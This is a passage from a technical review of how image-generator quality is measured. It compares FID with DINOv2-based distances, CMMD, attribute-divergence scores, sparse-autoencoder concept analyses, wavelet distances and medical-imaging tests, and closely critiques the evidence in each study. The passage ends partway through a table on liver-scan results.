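With Inception features, neither the Fréchet distance nor the Kernel Inception Distance tracked human error rates on the three collections of larger images. Distances computed with DINOv2, MAE or a large version of CLIP agreed far better with those error rates and no longer favoured GANs over diffusion models. SwAV and smaller versions of CLIP did poorly. How well a "CLIP distance" measures realism therefore depends on the version of CLIP.

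For any given encoder, the Fréchet distance, its extrapolation to unlimited images and the kernel distance ranked the generators almost identically. This agrees with the damage-detection tests by Gallegati and colleagues, in which the encoder also mattered more than the distance formula. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the Fréchet distance and replacing Inception with DINOv2. DINOv2 also needs fewer images, since 20,000 gave as small a relative error as 50,000 did with Inception.

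Their evidence against Inception is stronger than their evidence for DINOv2. They chose the encoder because it agreed with human data, then used the same data to demonstrate that agreement. Each high-resolution collection also has only 8 to 11 generators, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 or 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The work on image codes, discussed below, provides a fair test with new generators and new judges, and DINOv2 does fairly well on it.

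Stein and colleagues note that the Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2 is also biased, because it gives more weight to fidelity than to diversity. The strongly guided DiT-XL/2 still gets a very good score, despite having lost more than half of its variety within classes. The old FID was a better indicator of that loss.

### CMMD

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) changed both the encoder and the distance. They focused on text-to-image models, whose output is much more varied than the thousand categories Inception learned. Their measure, CMMD, is the maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel, computed on CLIP features.

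They report that FID contradicted human raters and failed two simpler tests where the right order was known in advance. It did not track the gradual improvement in images from generators that work in a series of steps, and it did not rise steadily as the researchers distorted images more. *M3-Score* (2026), which proposes a score for medical images, adds in its summary of this work that some distortions improved FID, while CMMD behaved consistently.

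This is consistent with the first test of FID by Heusel and colleagues, in which the score rose with every increase in blur, noise or swirl, because a score can respond correctly to the six kinds of damage they tested and still respond wrongly to others. JPEG compression also lowered the FID of generated churches, and Gao and colleagues trained a visible noise pattern that lowers FID.

*Rethinking FID* has less evidence from human raters than Stein and colleagues do. In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) list it and the original FID paper among the studies that either used one to three raters or did not report the number. If a study had so few raters, a disagreement between the score and human judgment may reflect only one person's opinion.

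### Training a generator on the distance

If FID measured realism, minimizing it should produce the most realistic images. Until recently nobody could do this properly, because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images and a training step can handle only about a thousand. The batch has to be that small because the computer must trace how every setting in the generator affects every image in it.

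*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, from April 2026, gets round this by keeping a running record. At each step, the generator produces 1,024 images, and the method updates its estimate of the average features:

μ(new) = 0.999 × μ(old) + 0.001 × μ(batch).

It does the same for the average products of features, which it uses to get the covariance. The Fréchet distance then uses the whole record, but only the current batch guides how the generator is adjusted. The researchers use the real images only once, to compute the reference mean and covariance.

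The running record is essential. Training a small one-step generator (pMF-B) on single batches worsened its FID from 3.31 to 3.84. Training it with the running record instead lowered its FID to 0.81. The largest generators reached 0.72.

The method can also make a slow generator fast. JiT-L normally needs 200 evaluations of its network per image. When limited to one, it produced little more than noise, with an FID of 291.59. After it was trained to reduce Inception's Fréchet distance, it reached an FID of 0.77 with one evaluation, compared with 2.59 for the original model with 200.

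### Scoring better than real photographs

The 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which generators don't train on, have an FID of 1.68. By this measure, the best generated images are closer to real photographs than other real photographs are. Two generators in the same comparison that weren't trained directly on the distance, BAR-L and RAE-XL, also score below 1.68, at 1.01 and 1.16.

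FID compares only the mean and covariance of a set of images with those of the training photographs, and new photographs match these only approximately. Sampling error probably accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.68, if it is as large as it was for the generators Chen and colleagues tested, and small differences between the training and validation collections presumably account for the rest. A generator can match the training mean and covariance more closely than new photographs do, because its training or its developers' choice of settings pushes it towards them, even if its images differ from photographs in other ways.

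*Representation Fréchet Loss* reports a study in which 17 participants compared pairs of three-by-three grids of images from the same ImageNet class. They chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or called it a tie, and cast 2,929 valid votes. Overall, they preferred real validation photographs to every generator's images, including those from the generator that came closest, which had an FID of 0.77.

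In the same study, people preferred all three retrained generators tested to their original versions. So lowering a Fréchet distance did make the pictures better, but not as good as an FID of less than half the photographs' score would suggest. However, those generators were trained on three encoders at once, so the votes don't show what training on Inception alone would have achieved.

### The best FID and the best pictures

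To compare encoders, the researchers retrained copies of pMF-B on different features and measured each copy on several networks. Raw distances can't be compared from one network to another, so they divided each by the distance that validation photographs get on the same network:

FDr = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training).

Validation photographs score 1 by definition. FDr⁶ averages this ratio over six networks: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP2 (the last two both trained on images with text).

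| Features used for retraining | FID | FDr, DINOv2 | FDr, MAE | FDr, SigLIP2 | FDr, CLIP | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
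| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 made FID worse than at the start. Yet the researchers judged from their own inspection of samples that these copies produced objects with better structure than the copy with an FID of 0.81. Someone selecting models by FID would have rejected them. Measurements on networks not used in the training support the researchers' judgement. For instance, CLIP's ratio barely changed when the generator trained on Inception, but fell by more than half when it trained on SigLIP2.

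For JiT-L, FID and the other measurements disagreed even more. Training on Inception features alone gave a better FID than the slow original, but FDr⁶ rose from 10.73 to 12.86. The combination in the last row of the table gave an FID of 0.85 and lowered FDr⁶ to 3.29.

The researchers also tried to make the failure as obvious as possible. They trained a generator to improve both FID and the Inception Score, with steps a hundred times larger than usual. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, and its Inception Score reached 660, nearly three times that of the validation photographs. But the images had unnatural colours and clear defects, and FDr⁶ was 50.66.

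### How far to trust the six-network ratio

FDr⁶ separates some generators that FID scores almost equally. LightningDiT and the pixel version of Drift-L have FIDs of 1.42 and 1.43, but their FDr⁶ values are 4.57 and 10.51. Unlike FID, FDr⁶ also ranks the validation photographs ahead of every generator tested, as human voters did.

*Representation Fréchet Loss* acknowledges that FDr⁶ depends on which networks go into the average, and that each of the six distances still compares only means and covariances. The researchers say that FDr⁶ should not be "a north star" or replace human evaluation, and they believe that all six networks miss some flaws in generated images.

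Another reason for caution is that the Fréchet distance is a squared distance. At an FDr of 2, the images are about 1.4 times as far from the training set as photographs are, although the paper describes them as twice as far.

The average also hides large disagreements. The best generator at the usual image size, with an FDr⁶ of 1.89, has these ratios:

| Network | FDr | Used in training this generator? |
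|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.35 | Yes |
| Inception-v3 | 0.46 | Yes |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 0.57 | No |
| DINOv2 | 1.74 | No |
| SigLIP2 | 2.46 | Yes |
| CLIP | 5.77 | No |

On three of the networks, the generated images score better than real photographs, so the problem that discredited FID already affects MAE and ConvNeXt too. CLIP alone contributes half of the total. Without it, the average would be 1.12, and the generated images would seem almost as realistic as real photographs. Three of the six networks were also used in training. The average over the other three is 2.69, which is probably a fairer estimate than the six-network average of 1.89, though still far below the 11.18 that the pixel version of Drift-L gets on the same three networks.

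A milder version of the same problem affects generators that learn partly from the features of existing networks, a practice called semantic distillation. In the comparison of multi-step models that work on compressed images, FDr⁶ ranged from 3.04 to 5.70 with semantic distillation and from 5.49 to 8.44 without it. Distillation may produce better images, but it may also lead a generator to reproduce what such networks respond to, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspected ImageNet-trained discriminators do.

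### Faces from a single GAN

FID matches people's judgments of realism much better when the images all come from one generator. Nierula and colleagues trained a GAN on a cleaned version of FFHQ and saved 24 checkpoints, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68. They showed 20 people 720 generated faces, 30 from each checkpoint, mixed with 720 photographs. Each picture appeared for about a third of a second, and the participant pressed a key for "real" or "fake".

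The lower the FID, the more often people took the faces for real. In the statistical model, each extra point of FID reduced the odds of a "real" answer by about 27 percent. People also took longer to reject faces from the later checkpoints, which suggests they were less sure. These results support the advice of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that FID is dependable for monitoring a training run.

This is a weak test of FID in particular, though. Nierula and colleagues kept a checkpoint only if its FID was lower than that of the one before, so ranking the checkpoints by FID also ranked them by training time. Almost any quantity that changes steadily during training would have predicted the answers about as well. The researchers also entered the photographs into the model with an FID of 0, which builds part of the expected relationship into the data.

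They then looked at the faces for which people's judgments and FID differed most. Badly drawn glasses and odd skin texture made people reject faces from checkpoints with a low FID, while well-drawn glasses made faces from checkpoints with a higher FID more convincing. Nierula and colleagues conclude that FID is insensitive to such details. That may be true, but this comparison can't establish it, because a single face has no FID. All 30 faces from a checkpoint shared one score, and some were bound to look better than others. To show that FID is insensitive to glasses, one would have to change only the glasses in a whole set of faces and see whether the score changed.

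The experiment does show that an average reveals little about individual pictures. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Images Speak Louder Than Scores*, found the same with diffusion models trained on ImageNet. Models with impressive FIDs often produced distorted images, especially in certain classes. They used a separate model that rates picture quality to find the bad images, then steered the generator away from the sampling paths that led to them. This improved the images without making FID worse.

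### Counting codes instead of averaging features

All the encoders above reduce an image to one list of features, mostly learned by training a network to tell things apart. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, argue that this is the wrong kind of training, because a network trained to recognise a hen in any light, sharp or blurred, learns to ignore the differences that make a picture look good or bad.

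They instead use a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, so it has to keep such details. It turns each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096. Their Codebook Histogram Distance (CHD) counts how often each code occurs in the real and the generated images and compares the shares *p* and *q* with the Hellinger distance,

√( ½ Σ (√*p* − √*q*)² ),

which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no codes in common. If two codes each made up half of the real images, and 90 and 10 percent of the generated ones, the distance would be 0.32. CHD averages this with a second distance based on which codes occur next to each other. It settles down with about 1,000 images, while FID needs more than 10,000.

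Jia and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings on HPDv3, a large collection of human preferences. They ranked nine text-to-image generators and a set of real images:

| Score | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, CLIP | 0.491 |
| KID, Inception | 0.515 |
| CMMD | 0.527 |
| FID | 0.648 |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | 0.782 |
| CHD | 0.867 |

DINOv2 needed an independent check, and in this one it beats Inception, while CLIP does not with either distance. CMMD gave Stable Diffusion 3 a slightly better score than the real images, although people ranked that generator seventh out of ten. Even the DINOv2 distance put one generator, Infinity, ahead of the real images, which people had rated highest.

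On a second benchmark, AGIQA, Jia and colleagues report correlations of 0.771 for FID, 0.657 for both CMMD and the DINOv2 distance, and 0.829 for CHD. These figures don't match the scores printed beside them. Ranking the six generators by those scores gives correlations of about 0.26 for FID, 0.31 for DINOv2, 0.49 for CMMD and 0.54 for CHD. The reported correlations would mean that the newer encoders are worse than Inception, but six generators are too few for either set of figures to support much of a conclusion.

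CHD's results on HPDv3 are promising, but so far they come from its inventors, who call it interpretable because an evaluator can see which codes a generator uses too often. That would help only if someone knew what the codes meant. A network learned the 4,096 codes in training, as Inception learned its features, and nobody has named them.

### Better agreement, no explanation

DINOv2 is a better choice than Inception for a single score that matches human judgments of realism, but it doesn't make the score any easier to explain. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) raises this objection to proposals to use CLIP or DINOv2, saying they merely change the feature space and still rely on "raw embeddings". A high DINOv2 distance doesn't show whether a generator draws hens with bad feet or puts every hen on the same lawn.

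Lee and Kim's directional method works with any encoder, but DINOv2, the better encoder, may be harder to interpret than Inception. Lee and Kim's concepts fitted DINOv2's leading direction less closely than Inception's, and the people Colin and colleagues tested had the most trouble with DINOv2's directions.

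## Can a score be built from features that people can name?

Lee and Kim start from the distance and look for feature names afterwards. An evaluator can instead start by listing named features that matter, such as "glasses" and "beard". The evaluator then measures each feature in every real and generated image and compares the two sets one feature at a time, which produces a table with one named feature per row.

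### Measuring an attribute

To fill in such a table, a program has to judge how strongly each image shows each attribute. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* uses CLIP, which turns images and words into vectors in the same space. The simplest measure, CLIPScore, is 100 times the cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a word's vector. But image vectors lie in one region of the space and word vectors in another, so the scores all fall within a narrow range, and an image can score about the same for two opposite attributes.

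The paper therefore measures each vector from the centre of its own region. The Heterogeneous CLIPScore (HCS) of image *x* for attribute *a* is

HCS(*x*, *a*) = 100 × cos( *I*(*x*) − *C*ᵢ, *T*(*a*) − *C*ₜ ),

where *I*(*x*) and *T*(*a*) are the CLIP vectors of the image and the word, *C*ᵢ is the average vector of the training images, and *C*ₜ is the average vector of the listed attributes.

The researchers tested this on CelebA, whose faces come with labels for 40 attributes. For each attribute, they counted the faces that had it and marked that many of the top-scoring faces as positive. On the 28 least subjective attributes, accuracy was 81.7 percent for HCS and 79.8 percent for CLIPScore. These figures overstate how well both scores detect attributes, because most faces lack most attributes. When HCS marked an attribute as present, it was right only about 62 percent of the time.

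### Single and paired attributes

For each attribute, the researchers smooth the scores of the real images into one curve and those of the generated images into another, then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the curves. The single-attribute divergence (SaD) is the average of these divergences over all attributes. The paired-attribute divergence (PaD) uses the joint distribution of two attributes instead and averages over all pairs, so a list of 20 attributes gives 190 divergences to average. The difference between an attribute's average scores in the real and generated images indicates whether the generator produces too much or too little of it.

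Suppose that a perfect detector answers only yes or no, and that it finds the following in 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces:

| | Real faces | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses, with or without a beard | 200 | 200 |
| Beard, with or without glasses | 200 | 200 |
| Glasses and a beard | 40 | 160 |
| Glasses only | 160 | 40 |
| Beard only | 160 | 40 |
| Neither | 640 | 760 |

Glasses and beards are each as common as they should be, so both single-attribute divergences are zero. The generator's fault is that it puts them on the same faces four times too often. The paired divergence is

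0.04 ln(0.04/0.16) + 2 × 0.16 ln(0.16/0.04) + 0.64 ln(0.64/0.76) = 0.28.

FID would add this fault to all the others, but the row for "glasses and beard" identifies it.

A similar test used real photographs, with three sets of 10,000 faces drawn from CelebA. Each set had the same numbers of men, women and pairs of glasses, but only men wore glasses in sets A and B, and only women did in set C. SaD was 1.52 between A and B and 1.51 between A and C, so it did not detect the reversal. The divergence for the pair "men and eyeglasses" rose from 5.68 between A and B to 251.34 between A and C. PaD, the average over all pairs, rose only from 6.14 to 9.60, so the value for that pair is much more informative than the average.

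### Scores that depend on the list

A flaw in HCS is that an image's score for one attribute depends on which others are on the list, because adding or removing an attribute moves the centre *C*ₜ. Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) prove in *RA-ClipScore* that with only two attributes, every image's score for one is minus its score for the other, because the centre lies halfway between the two words and they point in exactly opposite directions from it. If the list contained only "glasses" and "beard", no face could score high on both. With a list of six attributes, removing "long hair" reduced the score for "short hair" to almost zero, and removing "elder" nearly doubled the score for "young".

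To score an attribute such as glasses, one method compares an image with two sentences, "This is a photo of glasses" and "This is a photo without glasses", and converts the two similarities into a number between 0 and 1. Each attribute is therefore measured only against its own absence. The method also compares small patches of the image with the sentences, which helps with details such as glasses.

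Lu and colleagues' method is only slightly more accurate than CLIPScore and HCS. They added 12 irrelevant attributes to the CelebA list and calculated the average F1 score, which penalises both missed attributes and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Their method scored 45.0, CLIPScore 44.0 and HCS 42.1. Tuning the prompts on 1,000 labelled faces raised the score to 59.7, which suggests that the wording of the prompts causes many of the errors.

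Lu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with glasses on men and women. With their detector, the single-attribute divergence for glasses rose from 4.5 to 694, which they present as greater sensitivity. But this score should hardly change if the same number of faces in each set wear glasses. Either the sets had different numbers of faces with glasses, or the detector responds differently to glasses on women and on men.

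### What the attributes revealed about generators

These are some of the results in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* for generators trained on FFHQ, with 50,000 images from each. Lower is better in every column, and the divergences are in units of 10⁻⁷:

| Generator | SaD | PaD | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.5 | 19.2 | 3.17 |
| LDM, 50 steps | 10.4 | 25.4 | 12.18 |
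| LDM, 200 steps | 14.0 | 30.7 | 11.86 |
| iDDPM | 14.8 | 34.0 | 7.31 |
| Projected GAN | 17.6 | 41.5 | 5.45 |

Projected GAN has the second-best FID in the table but the worst attribute scores. Its faults include generating babies with beards. These results fit the earlier evidence that its FID overstates the quality of its faces.

For LDM, more steps slightly improved FID but worsened the attribute scores. The researchers found that the extra steps produced too many earrings and necklaces. Lu and colleagues also found worse attribute scores with 200 steps, but "bald" contributed most in their analysis. The choice of attribute list may also matter. When the original researchers took their attributes from automatic captions, the 200-step version had the better SaD in their table, 10.36 against 12.97. They say the trends did not change, so perhaps some columns are in the wrong order.

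They also compared two versions of Stable Diffusion on COCO captions, using the 30 most common suitable words in the captions as attributes. Version 2.1 had about twice the SaD of version 1.5 (48.2 against 24.4), and its images contained too few groups, people and plates. Version 1.5's largest shortfalls were in plates, groups and buildings. This result fits Lee and Kim's finding that version 1.5's pictures are simpler than COCO's, but is more specific.

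A table of scores for each attribute can still be summarised misleadingly. The paper bases its claim that diffusion models struggle with colour on iDDPM's SaD on cats, which was 46.9 for colours and 32.5 for shapes (lower is better). StyleGAN2 scored 112.1 for colours and 132.4 for shapes, so iDDPM was worse at colours than at shapes but far better than StyleGAN2 at both.

Attributes can also have a location. Lu and colleagues averaged their patch scores at each position in the image and subtracted the generated average from the real one. They found that BigGAN consistently draws electric guitars at about 45 degrees, while the guitars in ImageNet photographs vary more in angle. LDM places burritos too high in the picture. FID is poorly suited to finding such faults because of its pooling layer.

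### Concepts that nobody listed

A list of features written in advance leaves out any fault its author didn't think of. Sparse autoencoders offer a much longer list of features, which are named only afterwards.

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 concepts on DINOv2 features. To make the concepts less dependent on the random seed, they required each concept's direction to be a weighted average of real feature vectors. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a collection gathered from the web, and had four generators make images from the captions. For each concept, they subtracted its average activation on the real images from its average on the generated ones and converted the difference to a score from 0 to 1. They counted a concept as suppressed if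 its score was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9.

The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. The exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Few people would have listed the white space on documents as an attribute. The profiles of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had a correlation of 0.82, while version 1.5's profile had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's.

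Some of these differences may come from the captions rather than the generators. Web captions often leave out much of what is in the picture, and a generator has no information about a bird feeder that the caption doesn't mention. Bohacek and colleagues also found larger errors for rarer concepts, and attribute many of the blind spots to rarity. Chance could explain part of this pattern, since an average over a handful of images is unstable. But chance should exaggerate concepts about as often as it suppresses them, and the large errors were mostly suppressions.

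In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) built a test with known answers from pairs of sets of COCO photographs. In one pair, every photograph contains a dog, but surfboards appear only in the first set and motorcycles only in the second. The images with the distinguishing object make up between 5 and 50 percent of a set.

Their method works as follows:

1. Encode all the images with CLIP and convert the features to sparse-autoencoder activations.
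2. For each autoencoder unit, compare the distributions of its activations in the two sets.
3. Rank the units by the size of the difference, and use the averages to determine which set has more.
4. Label each top unit with the closest of 20,000 common English words.

Flora and colleagues scored the method by how close in meaning the best match among the top five units was to the right answer, with 1 for identical meanings. It averaged 0.548. An earlier method, VisDiff, averaged 0.298 and took more than five times as long. VisDiff captions random samples of images and asks a language model what distinguishes them. It did worse when the difference was rarer, perhaps because a random sample can miss a rare difference.

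The autoencoder failed when none of its units matched the missing object. To cover such gaps, Flora and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell the two sets apart, captioned the ten most distinctive images from each, and had a language model describe the difference. Combining the two methods raised the average similarity to 0.678. This is the best current evidence that a program can find and name a rare difference without a prepared list. However, the evidence comes from missing objects in real photographs, and Flora and colleagues say that style and composition remain an open problem. The labels can also be imprecise. On ImageNet, the unit for a missing class of protective covers was labeled "armor".

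### Frequency bands

All these detectors are trained networks with blind spots of their own. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues, 2025) avoids using a trained network by calculating features directly from the pixels.

The calculation replaces each two-by-two block of pixels with four numbers. The first is half the sum of the pixels. The others are half the difference between the sums of the top and bottom pairs, the left and right pairs, and the two diagonal pairs. If the top pixels are both 9 and the bottom ones both 1, the four numbers are 10, 8, 0 and 0, and the 8 records a horizontal edge. Doing this for every block produces four pictures, each half the width and height of the original. One is a smaller copy of the original and the other three record edges.

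The method repeats this on all four pictures, then on the resulting 16, and then on the next 64. The final 256 small pictures are wavelet packets, each containing detail of a particular fineness and orientation. For an image 256 pixels across, a packet has 16 by 16 positions in three colours, or 768 numbers. The Fréchet Wavelet Distance (FWD) is the average of the Fréchet distances for the 256 packets.

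Veeramacheneni and colleagues compared it with FID and the DINOv2 distance on images increasingly unlike ImageNet's. Projected FastGAN trained with an ImageNet network, while DDGAN, a hybrid of a GAN and a diffusion model, and StyleGAN2 did not:

| Images | Generator | FID | DINOv2 distance | FWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | Projected FastGAN | 6.4 | 686 | 1.39 |
| | DDGAN | 7.6 | 200 | 0.41 |
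| Faces (FFHQ) | Projected FastGAN | 4.1 | 593 | 0.65 |
| | StyleGAN2 | 4.3 | 420 | 0.31 |
| Wheat and rye fields | Projected FastGAN | 4.7 | 172 | 1.44 |
| | DDGAN | 26.2 | 233 | 1.36 |
| Satellite images | Projected FastGAN | 9.0 | 425 | 0.76 |
| | DDGAN | 23.6 | 405 | 0.12 |

In every comparison, Projected FastGAN has the better FID and the other generator has the better FWD. On CelebA-HQ, human judgments matched the FWD ranking. When shown a real and a generated picture together, people mistook the generated one for the real one in 32.5 percent of cases for DDGAN and 20.0 percent for Projected FastGAN.

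The result for the fields is much weaker. People chose the generated picture 57 percent of the time for DDGAN and 50 percent for Projected FastGAN, so they did no better than guessing with either generator. The two FWD scores also differ by only 6 percent. Veeramacheneni and colleagues still conclude that DINOv2 ranks the two generators in the wrong order here, perhaps because its training included few such images.

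When Veeramacheneni and colleagues repeated the selection trick of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, FID fell by 53 percent and the DINOv2 distance by 1.5 percent, while FWD rose by 18 percent. In tests with blur, random noise and JPEG compression, FWD and the DINOv2 distance tracked the damage more consistently than FID did. At the highest noise levels, FID fell as the noise increased.

Veeramacheneni and colleagues call a measure interpretable if people can understand how it produces its ranking. FWD meets that definition because an evaluator can look up the distance for each packet. A large distance in the finest packets means the generated pictures have the wrong pixel-level texture, for instance because they are too smooth. The distance doesn't show whether the smooth part is a hen's plumage or the lawn, and no packet corresponds to feet or beaks.

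The average has the same weakness as the single-attribute score. It compares each packet separately, so it does not measure how coarse and fine detail go together. In principle, a generator could match the real images on every packet and still put the texture of grass on the hen.

### Changing one feature of a face

Named features are also useful for testing encoders whose own features have no names. If an evaluator changes only the hats in a set of faces, the change in the Fréchet distance shows how much the encoder responds to hats. Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023) ran this test on six encoders in *F?D*.

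They generated 1,427 plain faces with light skin, short hair and no hats, glasses, make-up or facial hair. For each face, they made copies that changed one of 12 attributes and as little else as possible. They then built pairs of sets with 1,000 faces each. The difference between the two sets in the share of faces with the attribute ranged from 0 to 100 percentage points, and they repeated the random draw ten times at each step. In a second experiment, they blurred one of nine regions, such as the eyes or the nose, in real FFHQ photographs.

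Hats affected the distance most with Inception and SwAV, the two encoders trained on ImageNet images. Wrinkles, smooth skin, heavier faces and frowns had little effect. Blurring the eyes hardly changed the distance on either encoder, so a generator could consistently draw bad eyes with almost no increase in FID. SwAV learned without labels, which suggests that ImageNet's images alone can cause the problem.

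The encoders trained on faces had their own biases. FairFace, which classifies race, age and gender, responded strongly to hair length. A face-recognition network responded less to hair, which people can change, and most to a blurred nose. CLIP responded to every change tested, and Kabra and Balakrishnan recommend similar networks over those trained on ImageNet.

The edits were not perfectly isolated. Adding glasses also made the skin more wrinkled, because the generator had learned that older people wear glasses more often. The hats came from a different program, Stable Diffusion, which may have left its own traces in the pictures and so exaggerated the hats' effect. This matters less when comparing the encoders, since all six received the same pictures.

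Kabra and Balakrishnan also scored four face generators. These are the Fréchet distances on four of the encoders, which one can compare only within a column:

| Generator | Inception | CLIP | FairFace | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 17.8 |
| LDM | 10.0 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| EG3D | 16.5 | 7.0 | 34.2 | 162.0 |
| NVAE | 35.9 | 9.7 | 56.9 | 44.1 |

StyleGAN2 is best on the first three, but LDM is clearly best on the features that distinguish one person from another. The researchers suggest that LDM produces a wider range of identities. However, its precision on those features was the lowest of the four, at 37.8 percent, so no model is best on every measure even for these features alone.

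### Chance differences and weights

A longer table will have more rows that look wrong by chance. If an evaluator flags any difference large enough to arise by chance only 5 percent of the time, comparing two equally good sets will produce about one false alarm among 20 attributes, nine or ten among their 190 pairs, and 1,600 among 32,000 concepts.

*Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* compares two sets of 50,000 CelebA photographs, with glasses on 3,325 faces in one and 3,260 in the other. SaD was 0.63, and the attribute that contributed most was "beard", although neither set had anything wrong with it. Reducing the number of faces with glasses in the second set to 2,000 raised SaD to 0.89 and moved "eyeglasses" to the top. An evaluator therefore needs a baseline for each attribute from comparing two sets of real images, and should check any surprising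 result on a new batch of images. The paper recommends using more than 50,000 images, which is no fewer than people normally use for FID.

A table also can't be used to rank generators until someone decides how much each row counts, and taking a plain average is a decision to count every row equally. Of the 20 CelebA attributes that Lu and colleagues used to test their score, seven describe the hair on the head, so hair makes up more than a third of the average. None describes the shape of the eyes or the teeth, so a face with three rows of teeth could still have every listed attribute right.

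Different users would choose different weights. LDM's lead on identity might outweigh StyleGAN2's lead on the other three encoders for a company that needs varied faces to test a recognition system, but probably not for an illustrator who needs one convincing portrait.

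## Do specialised fields such as medicine need their own features?

In a medical scan, the feature that matters most may cover only a few pixels. Surgeons and radiotherapists need a scan to show the edge of a tumour in the right place, but none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories depends on that edge. Researchers still routinely use FID to score generators of medical images. They often want the generated scans for training other programs when real scans are scarce or private.

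### Simulated scans with known statistics

To find out whether a good FID means that a generator has learned the medically relevant features, Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks*, trained StyleGAN2 on simulated images whose statistics they knew. They used three kinds of image and chose different measurements for each:

- **Mammogram texture.** They measured 17 texture features that earlier researchers had used to make such simulations look realistic to radiologists.
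- **Ultrasound speckle.** This is the grainy pattern that many small reflecting particles produce. The ratio of the mean brightness to its standard deviation in an image indicates how densely the particles are packed.
- **Slices through virtual breasts.** These come in four types with different ratios of fat to glandular tissue, which affects both the risk of cancer and how well mammography works. The two tissues differ in brightness, so a program can find the ratio by counting pixels.

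Each generator trained on at least 100,000 images. The generated images looked realistic and matched the simulations in overall brightness and in how strongly nearby pixels were correlated. On the breast slices, FID stabilised during training, but the error in the fat-to-gland ratio kept fluctuating. The ratios in the simulated slices formed four distinct peaks, one for each breast type, but the generator left out or distorted many of them.

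In another test, Kelkar and colleagues blurred half of the mammogram textures to imitate images from a second, less sharp machine. FID was about as good as it was for the unmixed textures, although the generator failed to reproduce the coarseness and complexity of the blurred half.

A specialised measurement can mislead too. In one set of ultrasound images, 5 percent came from a denser arrangement of particles, which the generator did not reproduce. Yet the divergence between the real and generated speckle measurements was the lowest of all the ultrasound tests, presumably because such a small group hardly affects it. FID for this set was among the highest. The missing group became obvious only when the researchers plotted the whole distribution of the measurement.

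These experiments show that FID can level off while a medically important ratio is still wrong. Kelkar and colleagues did not test the images on a diagnostic task, so the experiments don't show how much such errors would matter in practice.

### Blurred tumour edges

In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) took real brain scans and blurred only the edges of the tumours, at three strengths. They report that FID, KID, precision, recall and nearly all the other measures they tried hardly changed.

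The blur did make a program worse at outlining tumours, a task called segmentation. The usual measure of an outline's accuracy is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the program's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect outline scores 1. The estimated Dice score fell from 0.948 on the undamaged scans to 0.932, 0.893 and 0.845 as the blur increased.

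This evidence is weaker than it looks. Another network predicted the Dice scores, although the scans came with correct outlines and Deo and colleagues could have measured the scores directly. That network may have reacted to the unfamiliar blur rather than to worse outlines. Their chart of the other measures also can't show that FID stayed the same. It plots each measure's percentage change relative to the others in the same test, and the Ct score changed so much more than the other 18 measures that they would look flat regardless. The claim therefore depends on the full figures in their supplement, but it is still plausible because a tumour's edge is a small part of a scan and Inception's pooling layer averages each feature over the whole image.

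In two other tests, FID improved when the set of images got worse. The first test replaced up to 45 percent of the images with copies of training images. A generator that did this would be useless as a source of new data and could reveal patients' scans. The second removed every scan with the rarest of three arrangements of an artery at the base of the brain.

### Encoders trained on medical scans

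An obvious remedy is to replace Inception's ImageNet features with features from a network trained on medical images. Several such networks are available, trained on RadImageNet's 1.35 million labelled CT, MRI and ultrasound images.

Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, tested this remedy on 16 StyleGAN2 generators. They trained four on each kind of image: chest X-rays, liver CT scans, brain MRI scans and heart MRI scans. The four generators in each group differed in augmentation, the altering of training images to compensate for a small dataset. The researchers computed Fréchet distances with 11 encoders. Eight of these came from four network designs, each trained once on ImageNet and once on RadImageNet, and the other three were trained only on ImageNet.

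Five people with medical degrees then judged 20 images for each generator, half of them real. These are the results for the liver scans. The distances are multiples of the real-real baseline, and both columns use the Inception-v3 design:

| Augmentation | Generated scans taken for real | Distance, trained on ImageNet | Distance, trained on RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
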